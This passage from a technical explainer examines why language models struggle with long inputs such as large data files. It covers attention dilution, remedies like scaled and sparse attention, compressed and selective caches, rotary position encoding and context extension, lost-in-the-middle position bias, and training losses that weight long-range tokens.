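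The model selects the first digit of the code at layer 19. As the collection grew, the right document's share of that layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. Content from wrong documents replaced the right document's content, so the later layers still received a fairly strong signal.

In the largest collection, BlockSearch wrote 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it was not repeating a stock answer either. This matches the wrong-record error described earlier.

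With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads still ranked the right document first for a third of the questions, but the model named it for less than a fifth. The layer contained the information, but the other heads ranked different documents first. With 10,000 documents, even the individual heads mostly failed to rank the right document first.

Dilution in the strict sense, the effect of having more competing documents, explains less than half of this collapse on the logarithmic scale that softmax uses. In the six heads that did most of the searching, the right document's odds of receiving attention fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection's growth accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others. The larger collection alone would have left the right document with about a fifth of these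 heads' attention, but it received only 0.2 percent.

The drop in its score must have come from the query. In BlockSearch, the tokens of a document attend only to that document, so their keys are practically the same in a small collection and a large one. But by layer 19, the earlier layers had mixed material from thousands of other documents into the query. Dilution in the early layers probably impaired the search in the later ones. If so, it does more damage than the formula for a single head suggests.

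The embedding search in the table is conventional search software that the researchers trained on the same data. It turns each document into one vector and returns the document whose vector is closest to the question's. This method doesn't divide attention among the documents, yet its accuracy still fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent, presumably because the larger collections contained more documents that resembled the correct one. Only the gap between BlockSearch and this baseline is good evidence of a problem with attention, and there was no gap with 1,000 documents.

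Gemini 3 Flash also declined, but it stayed within 4 points of the embedding search at every size, so most of its decline may come from harder collections and have little to do with dilution. This weakens Gollapudi and colleagues' use of the decline as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model.

### Sharper scores and shorter lists

If dilution grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the scores could grow with it too. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed multiplying every score by *s* log *n* before softmax, where *s* is a number that each head learns. A token that leads all the others by *Δ* then has a weight of about

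1 / (1 + *n*^(1 − *sΔ*))

This approaches 1 as the input grows if *Δ* is more than 1/*s*, and approaches 0 if it is less. With *s* at 0.43, the starting value that Gollapudi and colleagues used, the threshold is a lead of 2.3 points at any input length. Among the 2,000 order identifiers, a lead of 2 points would give a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.004, and a lead of 3 points would give 0.90 instead of 0.01. Scaling can't correct a wrong ranking, so if order 1043 wrongly has the highest score, the head will give it even more weight.

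Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then hid a seven-digit number in longer texts. The model with scaled scores could find the number in texts about ten times as long as its training sequences, while the ordinary model could find it only in short texts. Before the test, Nakanishi changed a setting in how both models represent position, without retraining them. This change hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so scaling is probably less effective against dilution than the comparison suggests.

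The alternative is to let fewer tokens compete. Gollapudi and colleagues had BlockSearch score all the documents at layer 16 and pass only the best 256 to the later layers. The results at 10,000 documents were as follows:

| Version of BlockSearch | Right document named |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2% |
| Extra constant in the softmax denominator | 2.5% |
| Scores scaled by log *n* | about 17% |
| Best 256 documents only | 18.8% |
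| Scaling and selection together | about 20% |

The extra constant, called an "attention sink", lets a head that finds nothing relevant produce a small output instead of a misleading one, but it can't restore the right document's share of attention. The last version nearly matched the embedding search's 20.2 percent, which fits the view that attention caused the gap. Selecting documents also carries a risk, because the later layers cannot recover a document that was left off the list. In the unscaled model, the list included the right document for 96 percent of the questions.

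One of the tests in this study resembles a file of records more closely. Each document is a short biography that lists many things a person likes, and a typical question is "Who likes Joshua Trees?". Every biography has the same form, and only two contain the answer, much as one order contains the brass doorstop. BlockSearch had no training on such questions. It answered 35 percent correctly with 46 biographies, 2 percent with 1,000 and none with 2,500. With scaling and selection, it answered 50, 28 and 26 percent correctly at those sizes, and 13.5 percent with 10,000. The embedding search found only 2.9 percent with 10,000, which suggests that attention can work better when a question depends on one detail inside a record.

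In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a function that gives tokens below a certain score a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant tokens need not reduce the weight on relevant ones. After training on sequences of 64 tokens in an artificial task, their model recalled the right items 95.3 percent of the time in sequences of 65,000 tokens. The researchers point out that a fixed cutoff can discard too much when many tokens are relevant, as they would be in a question about 160 refunds, so they let each attention head adjust its cutoff.

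Some evidence also comes from models in practical use. Many systems speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large one then checks. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026) found in *SHARPDRAFT* that the 32 highest-scoring tokens received a smaller share of attention in three such drafting models as a text grew. When they scaled the queries according to the number of tokens, without retraining, the large model accepted more of the drafts. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the speedup over working without drafts rose from 1.5 to 2.7 times. The researchers caution that content and position also change as a text grows, so the number of tokens may not be the only cause.

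### What a small model can show about a large one

Softmax works the same way in models of every size, and the pattern inside BlockSearch is not limited to one model. When Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the measurements on a version built from another small model, SmolLM2-360M, the right document's share of the output fell from 0.64 to less than 0.01. Such measurements require access to a model's internal values, which the team did not have for Gemini 3 Flash. They could only send it questions.

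BlockSearch can't show at what input length a frontier model would start to fail. Its largest test collection was about 40 times as large as those it trained on, whereas a model trained on long inputs can learn to produce the leads they require. Larger models also have more heads and layers in which to repeat a search. The newest frontier models retrieve almost perfectly from inputs of half a million tokens or more, so their developers have evidently limited dilution for lookups through training, changes to attention or both.

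### Why a total is harder than a lookup

A head that looks things up and a head that gathers statistics need opposite things from attention. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, who are not the group behind the tests on table cells, estimate how many tokens a head effectively uses by calculating

1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *wₙ*²)

The result is 1 if a single token has all the weight and *n* if all *n* tokens have equal weight. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer effectively used a few hundred tokens, and more as the input grew. Another head, in layer 29, used one or two at any length. A lookup head has to stay that narrow as the file gets longer, while a head that gathers information from the whole file has to widen. Multiplying all scores by log *n* helps lookup heads but can hurt heads that gather information, so Wang and colleagues let each head learn its own scaling.

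Even if a head spreads its attention equally over the amounts of the 160 refunds, giving each a weight of about 0.006, it outputs only the average of 160 value vectors. That average does not necessarily represent the average amount, let alone the total, especially since the tokenizer has split each amount into pieces such as "618" and "50". The model could use different heads for different groups of refunds, but its number of heads stays fixed as the shop adds orders. BlockSearch has 16 in each of its 28 layers, and large models have more.

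Exact counting is difficult partly because softmax weights add up to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 2,000 orders, 160 of them refunded, can measure the share that were refunded, which is 0.08. One more refund would raise the share to 0.0805. Many models store such values in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighboring numbers around 0.08 are about 0.0005 apart, so one refund is about the smallest change that a single stored number can register. In a file of 20,000 orders, one refund would change the share by only a tenth as much. A model can combine several numbers and heads, so this isn't a strict limit, but it helps explain why a model may easily estimate that about 8 percent of orders were refunded and still be unable to count the refunds exactly.

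According to Vasylenko and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues proved in 2024 that softmax attention can make the final vectors of two inputs almost identical when the only difference is one extra token. The difference between the vectors shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. Once it is smaller than the rounding error, the later steps process the two inputs as if they were the same. In a similar test by Vasylenko and colleagues, the difference shrank quickly with softmax but remained measurable up to 128,000 tokens with their own function. An extra refund in a long list is a small change of this kind, although a real order has about 50 tokens, many of them distinctive.

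Placing the question after the data adds another difficulty, because a token can only draw on what comes before it. If the user pastes the file and then asks about refunds above 500 dollars, the model processes every order without access to that condition. It then has to use the tokens after the question to apply the condition to all 2,000 orders. If the question comes first, the tokens of each order can draw on it, so the model can in principle check each order against the condition while processing it.

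The model must also add up the amounts. In principle, it could add 160 numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in eight rounds, which would fit into a few dozen layers. But it is doubtful that any model has learned to do this for amounts scattered through a file. Writing out intermediate results is more realistic, because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. If the model lists the refunds one by one, each step is close to a lookup.

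The steps are somewhat harder than a lookup by number. When the model has just listed order 1187, the other 159 refunds match the word "refunded" equally well, so the query also has to single out the next one after 1187. If it picks the one after that, the list will be missing an order, with no sign of the error.

### What cheaper designs leave out

A full-attention layer stores the keys and values of every token in a cache. Developers of models with long windows replace some or all of these layers with designs that use less memory or compute. The table shows four of these designs applied to the 100,000-token file. The window, compression rate and linear state size are round figures for illustration, but the 512 entries match the setting in a DeepSeek model.

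| Design | What a token after the file can draw on directly |
|---|---|
| Sliding window of 1,000 tokens | The last 20 orders |
| Compressed cache, 100 tokens per entry | 1,000 blends of about two orders each |
| Selection of the 512 best entries | Whatever scored highest for this token |
| Linear attention, 128 by 128 numbers per head | One running summary of all 2,000 orders |

A sliding window discards everything beyond a fixed distance. Order 1042 is the 42nd in the file, so about 98,000 tokens separate it from a question at the end. Information can travel farther in stages, because each layer can pass it on by up to one window. In theory, 40 layers with windows of 1,000 tokens could carry it 40,000 tokens, which isn't enough. In practice the reach is much shorter, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Sliding windows are good for working out which item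 belongs to which order, but other layers have to find the order.

A compressed cache merges the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens into one entry, using learned proportions. With 100 tokens per entry, the number of competing entries falls by a factor of 100, which reduces the attention-score lead that the relevant entry needs by 4.6 points. But orders 1041 and 1042 might share an entry, and the model would then have to determine from the blend which one the customer returned. Compression could preserve the share of refunds in the file better than the exact amount of one refund.

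Selection keeps individual entries but limits how many of them a token can use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines it with mild compression, in three steps:

1. The layer merges every few tokens into one cache entry.
2. A small, inexpensive scoring component, the indexer, rates every entry against the current token.
3. Ordinary attention then runs over only the highest-rated entries, plus the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

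DeepSeek-V4 alternates these layers with others that compress much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses selection in all but its first two layers and picks 512 entries at a time. To reduce computation further, some layers reuse the entries that an earlier layer picked. DeepSeek did not use one selection for the entire network because doing so limits performance.

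For a question about order 1042, 512 entries are enough if the indexer rates the right one highly. But selection is better at removing filler than at removing similar records, because the indexer will rate similar records next highest. If the right entry leads the other 511 by 10 points, its weight is 0.98. But when all 511 are identifiers of other orders and the lead is 2 points, the weight is 0.014, which is an improvement on 0.004 but still tiny.

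Whether one selection can include every record needed for the total depends on how many there are. The 512 selected entries could include all 160 refunds if the indexer identified them. A file of 20,000 orders, which would fill a million-token window, would contain about 1,600 refunds. These would be too far apart to share lightly compressed entries, so no single selection could include them all. The model could still cover them over many output tokens, since each token gets its own selection.

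These designs greatly reduce computation and memory use. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much computation per token and 10 percent as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only a quarter more computation per generated token at a million tokens than at 4,000. The part of its cache that grows with the input takes 890 bytes per token, partly because it stores most numbers in about 4 bits, so the file of orders would take about 89 megabytes. The first DeepSeek model used 437 times as much per token and would have needed 39 gigabytes for the same file.

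The loss of detail seems small in DeepSeek's tests. The company reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit storage, and says that V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with long inputs. The cache also has ample raw space. At 890 bytes per token, the sample order takes up about 44,500 bytes, some 360 times as much as its text. But whether the amount of a refund survives compression depends on what the model learned to preserve.

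Linear attention goes further and stores no separate entries. It leaves out the softmax and adds the product of each token's key and value to a table of fixed size. A query then retrieves every value in proportion to the raw match between the query and that value's key. The computation per token stays the same at any length. Because the weights don't have to add up to 1, linear attention avoids the dilution that Veličković and colleagues describe, but they note that it also makes ranking items much harder.

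The fixed size of the state explains part of the difficulty. If each key has 128 entries, at most 128 records can have completely distinct keys (at right angles to one another). With 2,000 orders, the keys have to overlap, so a query for order 1042 also retrieves traces of many others. Recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size state in other ways, face the same constraint. Both designs are therefore weak at looking up records in a large file, which is one reason to keep some full-attention layers alongside them.

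A running total, by contrast, is the easiest thing for such a state to hold. A count of refunds needs only one number, however long the file is. But the layer has to be counting refunds as it processes the file. If the question comes after the 2,000 orders, the layer has already processed them without it, and any detail the state did not keep is gone from that layer.

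## How position is represented, and why the middle of an input is used less

The attention formula compares the content of tokens, not their positions. By itself, it would match the word "refunded" equally well with the number of any order, whether that number was 6 tokens back or 6,000. Transformers therefore need a way to represent position. The usual method is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data.

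### Position as an angle

RoPE turns each query and key vector by an angle that grows with the token's position. Take vectors with only two entries, which can be drawn as arrows on paper, and a turn of *θ* per token. The query starts at angle *a* and belongs to the token at position *p*. The key starts at angle *b* and belongs to the token at position *i*. After the rotation, the arrows point at these angles:

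```
query:  a + pθ
key:    b + iθ
score:  |q| |k| cos(a − b + (p − i)θ)
```

The last line follows because the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. (That line leaves out the division by √*m*.) The positions appear only as the difference *p* − *i*, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the input.

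In the sample order, "refunded" comes 6 tokens after the "2" that ends the number 1042. Suppose both arrows have length 1 and start at the same angle, and *θ* is 10 degrees. RoPE then leaves them 60 degrees apart, and the score is cos 60°, or 0.5. The score is the same whether the tokens are at positions 6 and 12 or at positions 50,006 and 50,012. This suits a file of records, because what a head learns about the distance from an order's status to its number applies to every order.

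With a single speed, the scores would repeat. At 10 degrees per token, a key 42 tokens back would score the same as one 6 tokens back, because the arrow makes a full circle in between. Real heads add up the scores from many pairs of entries that turn at different speeds. In LLaMA 7B, a model Meta released in 2023, each head has 64 pairs. The fastest completes a circle in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

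### Enlarging a window by slowing the rotations

RoPE doesn't work at every input length, even though only the distance between tokens matters. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reports how the perplexity of LLaMA 7B, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, changes on longer inputs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. It rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096.

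The slow pairs are the likely cause. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 14 degrees, and 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle, so longer distances produce angles that did not occur in training. To see what could happen at those distances, the Meta group fitted curves of the same mathematical form as RoPE's scores to random points. The curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to 2,048 tokens but could exceed 8,000 beyond that. A single score that large would take practically all of a head's attention. This would explain why the model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900. The first 950 or so tokens of the input were still more than 2,048 tokens from the question, and their scores could outweigh all the others.

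Position interpolation avoids the unfamiliar angles by slowing every rotation. To extend the window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, it divides each position by 16, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 used to have. After 1,000 steps of further training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 6.77 at 32,768 tokens. Without the slower rotations, more than 10,000 steps of further training extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

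Slower rotations make it harder to tell nearby distances apart. In the two-dimensional example, the scores were 0.50 at a distance of 6 tokens and 0.64 at a distance of 5. With a rotation 16 times slower, the scores are 0.998 and 0.999.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) therefore slows only the pairs that need it. With its settings for LLaMA's original window, the 17 fastest pairs are unchanged, the 23 slowest are slowed by the full factor, and the 24 others are slowed by amounts in between. YaRN also multiplies all the attention scores by a factor that grows with the extension, about 1.6 for a sixteenfold one. This resembles a milder form of the scaling against attention dilution described earlier.

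Peng and colleagues extended the context window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens with 600 steps of further training. The training segments were no longer than about 65,000 tokens, but the model accepted inputs twice that long, and its perplexity kept falling, from 2.45 at 65,536 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072.

This is still weak evidence that the model can use such inputs. Perplexity is an average over all tokens, and nearby text is enough to predict most of them. The other main test, passkey retrieval, hides a five-digit number in meaningless text, so it resembles the single-needle test. A model could do well on both measures and still confuse similar orders or miss some of the 160 refunds.

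The Meta group also found that the choice of texts for the further training hardly mattered. They suggest that the model was only adapting to the new window, not acquiring new knowledge. If so, the method would take little computation, but a model that was poor at combining distant records before the extension would probably still be poor at it afterward.

### A JSON test from 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of position in long inputs. In one of its two tests, each input was a single JSON object with 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, and every key and value was a random 36-character identifier. The model had to return the value for one key, which the researchers placed at different positions in the object. There were 500 examples of each size. The largest objects had about 24,000 characters, at most a quarter of the length of the file of orders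 in most layouts.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct, an open model, did best when the pair was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, so a graph of their accuracy by position is U-shaped. With 300 pairs, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window got only 45.6 percent right at its worst position.

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect at every position and size, so even in 2023 the U-shape was not universal. With 140 pairs and the right one at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the value instead of giving the value. Because the code was not run, the model failed to return the value.

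The weakness almost disappeared when the researchers put the key both before and after the data. All the models then scored almost perfectly, and the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo made no mistakes with 300 pairs. This is the advantage, described earlier, of placing the question before the data.

Repeating the question barely helped in the study's other test, in which the models answered real search questions from 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20 percent of its accuracy when that passage moved to the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest scores were below the 56.1 percent it achieved with none. Repeating the question may have helped so little because matching a passage to a question takes more than finding an identical string.

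This test also compared versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Their results were nearly identical on inputs that fit both windows. The larger window let the model accept 30 passages, but it did not improve how the model used 10 or 20.

### The effect in newer models

Retrieval tests now show a much smaller weakness in the middle of inputs. The needle's position made no notable difference in the 2025 tests by Hong and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect MRCR score on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so it showed no weakness in the middle at those lengths, at least on that task. On longer inputs, where its score is slightly lower, the average doesn't show whether the errors cluster in the middle.

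Results on structured data are less reassuring, though they come from older models. In the tests described earlier, models were worse at locating table cells in the middle, but they favored late records in merged JSON objects. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Users therefore can't assume that position bias is U-shaped.

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) found that when an answer needed several pieces of evidence, accuracy fell as the pieces moved away from the ends of the input, and also as they moved away from each other. A model could have this weakness even if it scored very well at finding one record.

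### How the architecture can produce a U-shape

One explanation starts from two features of nearly every large language model. The causal mask lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A residual connection adds a layer's output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it.

Imagine an input of four tokens and a network that has learned nothing, so that each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can use. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last one, whose final vector determines the next word:

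| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half of each vector carried over | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With two layers, information from the first token reaches the last token directly and through tokens 2 and 3, which have already absorbed some of it. Token 3 has fewer routes to the last token, so there is a strong bias toward the beginning of the input. The residual connections in the bottom row let the last token keep much of its own content, which increases the influence of the end of the input and makes the pattern U-shaped.

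*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without residual connections, the preference for earlier tokens grows with every layer until the first token has all the influence, though this doesn't happen in real models.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added the residual connections and derived exact formulas for the U-shape. For a network of *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of a very long input is proportional to

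(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

With 24 layers, this is about 10⁻²⁶ in the middle of the input. Residual connections make the gap far smaller, because they let information skip layers.

To test the theory, Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change in each input token affected the last token's final vector in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, before any training. Plotted against token position, the influence formed a U, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. After ordinary training, the U remained, and the ratio grew to about 1,000.

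The trained model also had sharp peaks of influence where one document ended and another began, even without a separator. If models treat the boundaries between JSON records similarly, the structure of a file could partly counteract the bias, but the experiment used prose.

In an untrained network, queries and keys point in random directions, so rotating them with RoPE can't favor any distance. Training can give them directions that make the rotation favor some distances. The evidence therefore doesn't establish Chowdhury's conclusion that changing RoPE treats only a symptom.

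*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) gives position encoding a larger role. In their theory, the causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while residual connections and any position encoding that favors nearby tokens shift it toward recent ones. The balance differs between models, so influence is often U-shaped across the input, with the middle lowest, but it doesn't have to be.

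The theory was compared with measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, mostly on inputs of 256 tokens. Its predictions were off by 0.09 on average, on a scale where 1 means that all the influence is at the wrong end. A theory that leaves out residual connections was off by 0.62.

The close match is less impressive for models with RoPE, because the predictions use attention patterns averaged from the trained models, which include some learned content. For models with ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE that subtracts a fixed penalty for each token of distance, the predictions still fit well after the learned content was removed from the attention scores.

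### How training can produce one

In *Lost in the Middle*, which shares its main title with the 2023 study, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trace the U-shape to the tasks models are trained on. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items.

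Models trained to recall whole lists got nearly every item right, though they tended to begin with the first ones, while models trained to recall the last few items favored the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks, their accuracy on whole lists was U-shaped, higher for items at the start and end than for those in the middle. The Llama model was almost perfect at every position, but it began its recall at either end of the list, so the same bias seemed to be present without causing errors.

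The researchers attribute the U-shape only partly to training. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, showed no bias toward the beginning of a list when it was trained to recall whole lists. When the researchers disrupted the layers that put most of their attention on the first token, the GPT-2 models' recall lost its U-shape, though recall of the last few items hardly changed.

### Which predictions separate the explanations

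If the architecture alone determined the shape, a U would appear before training and survive any choice of training task. If training alone determined it, an untrained network would have no U, and the shape would follow the task. The experiments support each view on a different measure:

| Test | Architecture alone predicts | Training alone predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | A U | No U | A U in influence (Chowdhury) |
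| Same model, different recall tasks | The same shape | A different shape for each task | Recall followed the task (Salvatore and colleagues) |
| Attention made stronger or weaker relative to the residual connections | A shift toward early or recent tokens | No particular shift | The predicted shift in all 24 comparisons (Herasimchyk and colleagues) |

A token in the middle can have little influence on average and still determine the answer when a question depends on it, so low influence does not necessarily mean low accuracy. Neither structural study measured retrieval accuracy, and both state this limitation. Most plausibly, the architecture gives a model an initial bias, and training determines how much of this bias turns into errors. This would also explain how GPT-6 Astra can reach a perfect retrieval score even if it has a causal mask and residual connections like other models.

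Some older results don't fit either simple view. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B was more accurate only when the relevant information was at the end of the input, while the 13B and 70B versions had U-shaped accuracy curves, with higher accuracy at both the start and the end. All three have the same basic architecture. Flan-UL2 reads its input without a causal mask. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the longest it was trained on, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, its curve was U-shaped too. The causal mask can't explain that, so unfamiliar lengths may be a separate cause.

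A more decisive test would train a large model on text in which the needed evidence is equally likely to appear at any position, then measure influence and accuracy by position. If accuracy were the same at every position while influence remained U-shaped, the architecture would bias the model but not limit what it can retrieve. The result for whole-list recall suggests this, but those lists had only 64 items.

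### Distance in the text and distance in the data

RoPE represents position along a single line from the first token to the last, but a JSON object is a tree and a table is a grid. Writing either one as text puts some closely related values far apart and some unrelated ones next to each other.

Suppose that the shop groups its 2,000 orders under 20 customers, with 100 orders each, and states the currency once at the top:

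```json
{"currency": "USD", "customers": [{"name": "Okafor", "orders": [ … ]}, … ]}
```

The last of Okafor's orders is three steps from Okafor's name in the tree: up to the list of orders, up to the customer, and down to the name. The next customer's name is five steps away. In the text, the distances are reversed:

| From the end of Okafor's last order to | Steps in the tree | Distance in tokens |
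|---|---|---|
| Okafor's name | 3 | About 4,900 |
| The next customer's name | 5 | About 10 |

A head that favors nearby tokens would therefore lead the model to the wrong customer. The currency applies to every amount, but it is even farther away than Okafor's name. For the last order in the file, it is about 98,000 tokens back.

The cell to the left in a table is usually a few tokens back, but the cell above is a whole row back, which is 160 tokens in a table with 40 columns of 4 tokens each. A head could learn to look back by a fixed distance if all rows were equally long, but they rarely are. In the shop's CSV table, the row for a refund of 618.50 dollars takes 8 tokens, while the row for a refund of 1204.00 dollars takes 9 because the tokenizer splits "1204" in two. After eight 9-token rows, a head that looked back 8 tokens per row would be off by about one row. Attention to regularly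 spaced cells, the "multi-slash" pattern described earlier, can therefore only be a rough guide to the columns, and the model must also use the separators and the content of the cells.

Token positions also depend on choices unrelated to the data. The sequence of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so a program could write the items in a customer's order before its identifier without changing the information. A model with a position bias might answer differently after that change, or if the shop sorted the file another way.

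The shop can repeat the customer's name in every order. This would add at least 12,000 tokens, more than a tenth of the file's length, but put the name within about 50 tokens of everything else in the order. For a question about one customer's refunds, that is probably worth the extra length, because the model could then judge each order from its own text, without tracing it to a name that may be thousands of tokens away.

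## What training teaches a model about distant text

In pretraining, a model learns by predicting the next token of a text, again and again. For a text of *n* tokens, the quantity that training lowers, called the loss, is

```
loss = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]
```

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss. Because the loss is a plain average, a comma counts as much as a number that the model could predict only by using text from 50,000 tokens earlier.

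### An average that nearby text can satisfy

A language model can usually predict the next token from a short stretch of preceding text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled points in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. At each point, they measured how much of the preceding text a model needed to predict the next token correctly and with some confidence. For 75 to 80 percent of the samples, the last 96 tokens were enough.

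That share is probably somewhat too high for text in general, because the researchers counted only tokens that their models could predict from the full text. This excluded tokens that depended on distant passages the models failed to use. The models also needed more of the text when the researchers compared probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the top choice.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, searched 16 million tokens of web text for rare pairs of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. A model could predict the second token of such a pair by looking up the earlier occurrence and copying it. Only 1.7 percent of all tokens completed such a pair, and only 0.3 percent completed one whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back.

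If a model learned to raise its probability for all those distant cases from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss would fall by 0.003 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), or about 0.0066, from an average of about 2.4. Almost any small improvement in grammar or vocabulary would lower the loss by as much.

This helps explain why *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models with much longer windows.

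A model gains even less from reading distant text in data files than in prose. When the sample order is written on one line, 38 of its 49 pieces are field names, punctuation or spaces. After a few orders, a model can predict nearly all of these from the current order and the one before, without the distant ones. The other 11 are values, and most are hard to predict even with the distant orders, since no earlier order shows that the next total will be 618.50.

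There are exceptions, such as a repeated customer name. If the file ended with the sum of all refunds, a model would have to use all 2,000 orders to predict it, but that sum would account for only a handful of the 98,000 terms in the average.

### Weighting the tokens that need distant text

One remedy is to give more weight to the few tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, compute each token's probability twice, once from the full text and once from only the most recent part. The difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities measures how much the distant text contributed. In government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens had a difference above 2, which means the full text made them more than 7 times as likely.

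Their measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity of those tokens alone, leaving out any that stay improbable even with the full text. Across a range of models, it tracked scores on long-input benchmarks far better than ordinary perplexity did. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
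|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The same idea gives a training loss, LongCE, which weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a maximum of 5. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with the full text therefore counts four times as much. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books with each loss and tested it on LongEval, where the model must retrieve a number from one of 1,350 similar lines, much like a lookup in a data file. Accuracy was 46 percent with LongCE and 24 percent with the ordinary loss. When they fine-tuned on scientific papers instead, accuracy was 16 and 14 percent, so the benefit depends heavily on the training text.

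Later results vary just as much. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) reports that LongCE improved Llama 3 8B by 13 points per billion training tokens on a set of real-world tasks, while ordinary tuning on long documents added 0.3. In the original tests on LongBench, LongCE never beat the ordinary loss by more than 3 points.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, counted how many tokens of the same document came before each token, a simpler criterion that doesn't require a second probability. When several documents share a training sequence, the model usually can't use one document to predict tokens in another, so a token near the end of a 16,000-token sequence may have only a few hundred usable tokens before it. In one such stream of training text, 72.6 percent of the loss came from tokens with fewer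 than about 4,000 usable tokens before them. If a single document had filled each sequence, the figure would have been about 25 percent.

They then gave extra weight to tokens with a lot of usable text before them. This raised the share of the loss from tokens with at least 4,000 usable tokens before them only slightly, from 27.4 to 30.3 percent. But with the same documents and the same amount of training, scores rose in all 28 comparisons, which covered seven models, two benchmarks, and inputs both within and beyond the training length. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 17.9 points. Llama 3.2 3B gained the most, with its RULER score rising from 58 to 76 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which already scored 87, gained 2 points. All seven models are small, and the pattern suggests that a stronger model would gain less.

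These results support the tentative hypothesis in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) that giving every token equal weight contributes to poor use of long inputs.

### How often each distance occurs in training

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, first set out a related explanation. RoPE represents the distance between two tokens, and a model may handle a distance badly if it rarely came up in training. The number of token pairs at distance *i* is

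*f*(*i*) = the sum, over all training texts, of max(length − *i*, 0)

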